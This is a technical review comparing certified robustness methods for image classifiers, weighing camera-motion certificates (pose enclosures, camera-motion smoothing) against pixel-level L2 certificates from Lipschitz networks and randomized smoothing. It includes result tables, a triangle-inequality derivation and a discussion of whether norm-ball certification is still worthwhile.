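*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses the geometry of flat objects to certify where the camera is. The method starts from a known target, such as a stop sign or the standard markings of a runway. It divides the possible camera poses into boxes and computes in advance, for each box, every pixel that the target could cover from any pose inside it. When a photograph arrives, the method discards the boxes that are inconsistent with it and narrows down the others. The remaining boxes are guaranteed to contain the true pose, provided that the number of wrong pixels stays within a stated limit.

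Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, build a network that models how the camera forms an image. Its weights follow from the camera's focal length and the shape of the target, so it needs no training. They use it to generate images for training a second network, which estimates the pose with a certified limit on its error. The guarantee holds only if the whole target is in view and poses that are far apart produce different images.

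Both methods work on black-and-white images from event cameras, which respond to changes in brightness, and both let all six pose coordinates vary together. Classifiers could benefit from the enclosures of Ladner and colleagues, which also allow for errors in the focal length and the target's shape, whereas certificates for classifiers treat both as exactly known. A robot could also use a certified pose to check whether its camera is still within the range for which its classifier has a certificate, which is currently only an assumption.

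## How camera-motion certificates compare with pixel-level certificates

The ImageNet certificates of Cohen and colleagues date from 2019, so a fair comparison needs newer pixel-level results first.

### Pixel-level certification in 2025 and 2026

For L2 changes, two approaches currently lead, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026): randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks. A Lipschitz network has a known limit L on how fast its scores can change as the image changes. Its certified L2 radius, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, is

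(top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, no change smaller than about 0.71 can alter the label. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid L for most standard networks, but this L is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer with a limit of 1 and train the network for wide margins. The certificate is deterministic and requires only one run of the network.

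Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The Hu who wrote the camera-motion papers is a different person. The table gives their best results in percent. They also trained the CIFAR networks on synthetic images.

| Images | Unperturbed | L2 radius 0.14 | L2 radius 0.28 | L2 radius 0.42 | L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
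| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

Larger networks improve certified accuracy only modestly. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, or 40.7 percent when trained with additional synthetic images. LipNeXt, which is about 23 times as large, reached 41.2 percent without synthetic images.

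Smoothing had already done better than this in 2019, with 49 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Each certificate needed 100,000 noisy copies of the image and had a small chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, Lipschitz networks therefore offer deterministic certificates that take less computation, but they do not certify larger radii.

The largest reported gain is for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 84.3 percent at radius 0.5 and 76.1 percent at radius 3, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 percent for the best earlier method. The method calculates the effect of the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. Real networks aren't linear, so the figures are proofs only if the approximation error is bounded. There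 is good reason to check for such a bound, because accuracy falls only eight points while the radius grows sixfold.

Verifiers for ordinary networks are still slow when the bounds must be tight. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports certifying 86 percent of inputs at radius 0.1 on a network with one hidden layer. This took 45 minutes per image, down from 329 minutes with an older method. A looser method took 19 seconds and certified 52 percent.

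### The methods side by side

Degrees and norm units don't convert into each other, but both can be compared by how far the picture moves. For yaw, this is the shift of the image centre. For an L2 radius, it is how far a single vertical black-and-white edge, running the full height of a colour picture, must move to change the image by that radius. If each pixel blends the light falling on it, moving the edge by a fraction s of a pixel changes the image by s · √(3h), where h is the number of rows. The table uses this measure for the two pixel-level methods.

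| Method and year | Images | Radius | Shift, % of image width | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing, 2022 | MetaRoom, 160 × 90 | Yaw ±2.5° | 10.5 | 96.7% |
| Pixel-wise smoothing, 2024 | MetaRoom, 160 × 90 | Yaw ±0.25° | 1.1 | 15% |
| Deterministic, point-cloud box, 2026 | MetaRoom, 56 × 32 | Yaw ±0.00025° (typical) | 0.001 | 93 of 100 problems |
| Deterministic, flat scene, 2026 | MNIST | Yaw 0 to 5° | 13 | 25% |
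| Deterministic, flat scene, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Yaw 0 to 5° | 13 | 7% |
| Deterministic, flat scene, 2026 | Runways, 32 × 32 | Rotation of 1° | 1.5 | 1% |
| Pixel smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 0.009 | 49% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 0.05 | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 0.14 | 55.8% |

Almost none of these rows can be ranked against each other. The first two share a room and a test set, but their radii differ tenfold and their training also differs. The only matched pair is the comparison at 10 mm of depth translation in the 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, and even there only one of the two methods could use the denoiser. Ladner and colleagues' competition figure counts problems on two axes rather than test images. Durand and colleagues' digit and CIFAR-10 ranges run in one direction only, and their runway percentage excludes images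 that the network misclassified from the start. The edge is also a rough reference, since real images contain many faint edges instead of one strong one, so the shift column supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons.

The orders of magnitude are still informative. Camera motion smoothing covers a shift about 200 times as large as the Lipschitz network does at an L2 radius of 0.14. In MetaRoom terms, that radius on the 32-row images covers a sideways movement of about 0.3 mm past such an edge. An edge with a fifth of the contrast would allow 1.4 mm.

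#### What the guarantee covers

Brau and colleagues define robustness for any measure of distance between inputs. Pixel-level certificates measure that distance in brightness and camera-motion certificates measure it in metres or degrees, but neither kind shows that the label is correct.

Software errors can undermine deterministic pixel-level certificates too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in an existing Lipschitz certifier, two of them coding errors and one due to rounding. One of the coding errors meant that someone who chose a network's initial weights could make the program certify images on which the network wasn't robust.

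#### Scene knowledge and cost

A pixel-level certificate needs no scene geometry, so a robot can compute one for each photograph as it arrives, even in a room that nobody has scanned.

Computing the pixel bounds can also take most of the computing time. For CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues spent an average of 1,859 seconds on the pixel bounds and 41 seconds on verifying the network. For traffic signs, they spent 293 seconds on the bounds and 5,324 on verification. A Lipschitz network requires neither step. Camera motion smoothing needs no pixel bounds, but it must produce its views again for every prediction.

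### One large ball or many small ones

A pixel-level certificate would cover a camera motion if it held for a whole norm ball containing every view in the range. Durand and colleagues object that such a ball is too loose an enclosure to prove anything about. For larger motions, no such certificate can exist, because the classifier's label changes somewhere within the ball.

Two MetaRoom images of 160 by 90 pixels could be identical except that one shows an apple on the table and the other shows a wine glass. If the objects are about 10 cm across, roughly 190 pixels differ. Even if each of their colour values differs by half the full range, the images are only about 12 apart in L2. Yawing the camera by 2.5 degrees in the apple scene moves the whole textured room. If a typical colour value changes by a tenth of the range, the new image is about 21 away from the original. An L2 ball around the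 apple image that is large enough to contain the yawed view therefore also contains the wine glass image, so a certificate for that ball would require the classifier to label the glass an apple.

Pixel-wise smoothing avoids this by using many small balls. Each has a radius of perhaps 1, much less than the distance to the wine glass, and together they form a thin tube around the images the camera records.

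A Lipschitz network could supply the balls instead of smoothing, giving a deterministic ball at each view from one run of the network. The 10 mm depth range would then take 3,500 runs instead of the 35 million that smoothing needs with 10,000 noisy copies per view. If each ball had a radius of 1, neighbouring views could differ by up to 1.41, not much less than the 1.64 in the smoothing example with σ = 0.5. None of the camera-motion experiments described here tried this. It may fail because Lipschitz networks with such radii are not very accurate, but testing it seems to need little compute.

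### Camera motion and pixel noise together

A camera-motion certificate alone doesn't protect against pixel noise. A classifier could label every image along the camera's path correctly and still misclassify every image that differs from those by a small change in pixel values. Camera motion smoothing doesn't rule this out, because all its votes come from views without added pixel noise.

Pixel-wise smoothing gives some protection, and the amount follows from the triangle inequality. M is again the largest L2 distance from any image in the range to its nearest view. The certificate requires that all the views have the same top label A and that M be smaller than R, the smallest of the views' certified radii.

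Suppose the camera is at some pose α in the range and its sensor adds an error δ to the pixel values. The classifier then receives φ(x, α) + δ. If xᵢ is the nearest view to φ(x, α),

‖φ(x, α) + δ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ‖φ(x, α) − xᵢ‖ + ‖δ‖ ≤ M + ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is below R whenever

‖δ‖ < R − M,

and the noisy image then lies inside the ball around xᵢ, where the label is A. This holds at every pose in the range and for every δ of that size, including one that an attacker picks after seeing the pose. It needs no further samples, and the confidence is the same as for the original certificate. Two certificates for different camera axes don't combine like this. Pixel noise does, because the balls already surround the displaced views.

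How much noise is that? Take R = 1.16 and neighbouring views that differ by at most 1.2. By the patchwork argument, M is at most 1.2/√2, or 0.85, which leaves 0.31. A full MetaRoom image has 43,200 colour values, so spread evenly, 0.31 allows each of them to change by about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255. Concentrated on a single value, it allows 79 levels. More views can reduce M and so increase the margin, but it never exceeds R. (With the quantile shortcut, the true M may be larger than calculated, which leaves the margin unproved.)

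The same margin could in principle extend the certificate from computed images to a real camera, since the derivation holds for any source of δ. If the photograph at each pose differs from the computed image by less than R − M, the label holds for the photograph as well. But this limits the average error to 0.4 brightness levels, and any rendering from a point cloud is likely to have a much larger error.

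Deterministic verifiers could offer a combined guarantee more directly by widening each pixel's bounds by ε in both directions before starting the proof. A successful proof would then cover the camera motion plus any L-infinity noise up to ε, but the verification problem would be harder.

### The dispute over norm-ball certificates

Companies deploy networks that small pixel changes can fool, and few of them use certified defences. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) therefore re-examine the field in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓp refers to norms such as L2 and L-infinity. They answer yes, but also present the objection that the norm-ball threat model is too weak, because real attackers don't keep to small pixel changes, and too strong, because it lets the attacker set every pixel at will, which requires complete control of the input.

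Pixel-level certificates miss realistic camera motion and cover changes that camera motion can't cause. A yaw of half a degree can move an image far outside any certified norm ball. Yet the certificate has to hold for independent changes to 5,376 pixel values, which a vibrating mount can't produce. This unnecessary protection seems to reduce accuracy. LipNeXt classified 57 percent of unperturbed ImageNet photographs correctly when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41 percent when trained for a radius of 1. On MetaRoom, pixel-wise smoothing with σ = 0.75 classified 31 percent of the unmoved images correctly, compared with 87 percent for camera motion smoothing in 2022, although the training also differed.

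Mangal and colleagues reply that there is no trade-off in principle. If images with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, some function with a Lipschitz bound is perfectly accurate and robust at radius ε. The apple and the wine glass are 12 apart, so they meet this condition for any ε up to 6. At least for that pair, then, the loss of accuracy at a radius near 1 isn't inevitable. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to train such a function, and the accuracy is lost in training.

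They also call norm robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. I partly agree for cameras, because a poor sensor shouldn't change the label, but the usual radii are too small to meet that requirement.

Random noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level, on an image of 5,376 values, has an L2 norm of about 0.29, about twice the commonly used radius of 0.14. Such noise will rarely point in the worst direction, so the label probably won't change, but a certificate with a radius of 0.14 doesn't guarantee this.

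The best argument for pixel-level certificates is that a norm ball is at least exactly specified. Nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person", and a second network that judges similarity would be as easy to fool as the first. Camera motion is a partial exception, since the projection formula specifies it exactly once the scene is known. The argument still applies where the scene can't be known, as in an unfamiliar room.

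They also argue that methods for norm balls carry over to other threat models. This holds for camera motion, where both smoothing methods build on the L2 certificate for pixel noise.

#### Does training for one help with the other?

Mangal and colleagues cite findings that norm robustness improves robustness to other changes, but none of their examples involves camera motion. The clearest evidence of such a benefit for camera motion is the gain from the denoiser in the 2024 experiments, but that result is specific to a method that already adds pixel noise.

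Durand and colleagues provide contrary evidence. Some of their benchmark networks were trained on worst-case pixel changes, yet the certified shares for pitch and yaw were still low. They suggest that roll and sideways translation did better partly because pixel-level attacks approximate them well. This is hard to believe for a 5-degree roll, which changes parts of the image far more than a typical norm ball allows. They didn't compare these networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same design, so their results show that pixel-level training isn't enough but leave open whether it helps.

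Training for pixel noise and camera motion at once may even hurt, which could partly explain why camera motion smoothing did so much worse with the 2024 networks than with the 2022 ones. But the 2024 training also mixed all six axes, so the noise may not be the cause. Hu and colleagues never tested their 2022 motion-trained networks against pixel noise, so there is no evidence on whether motion training helps against it.

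Mangal and colleagues think certification is mainly useful when training prepares the network for it, and they count simple heuristics as preparation. Training on random camera motions qualifies by that standard, and it helped in every comparison from 2022. Durand and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their runway classifier's low certified shares, and they name robust training as the next step.
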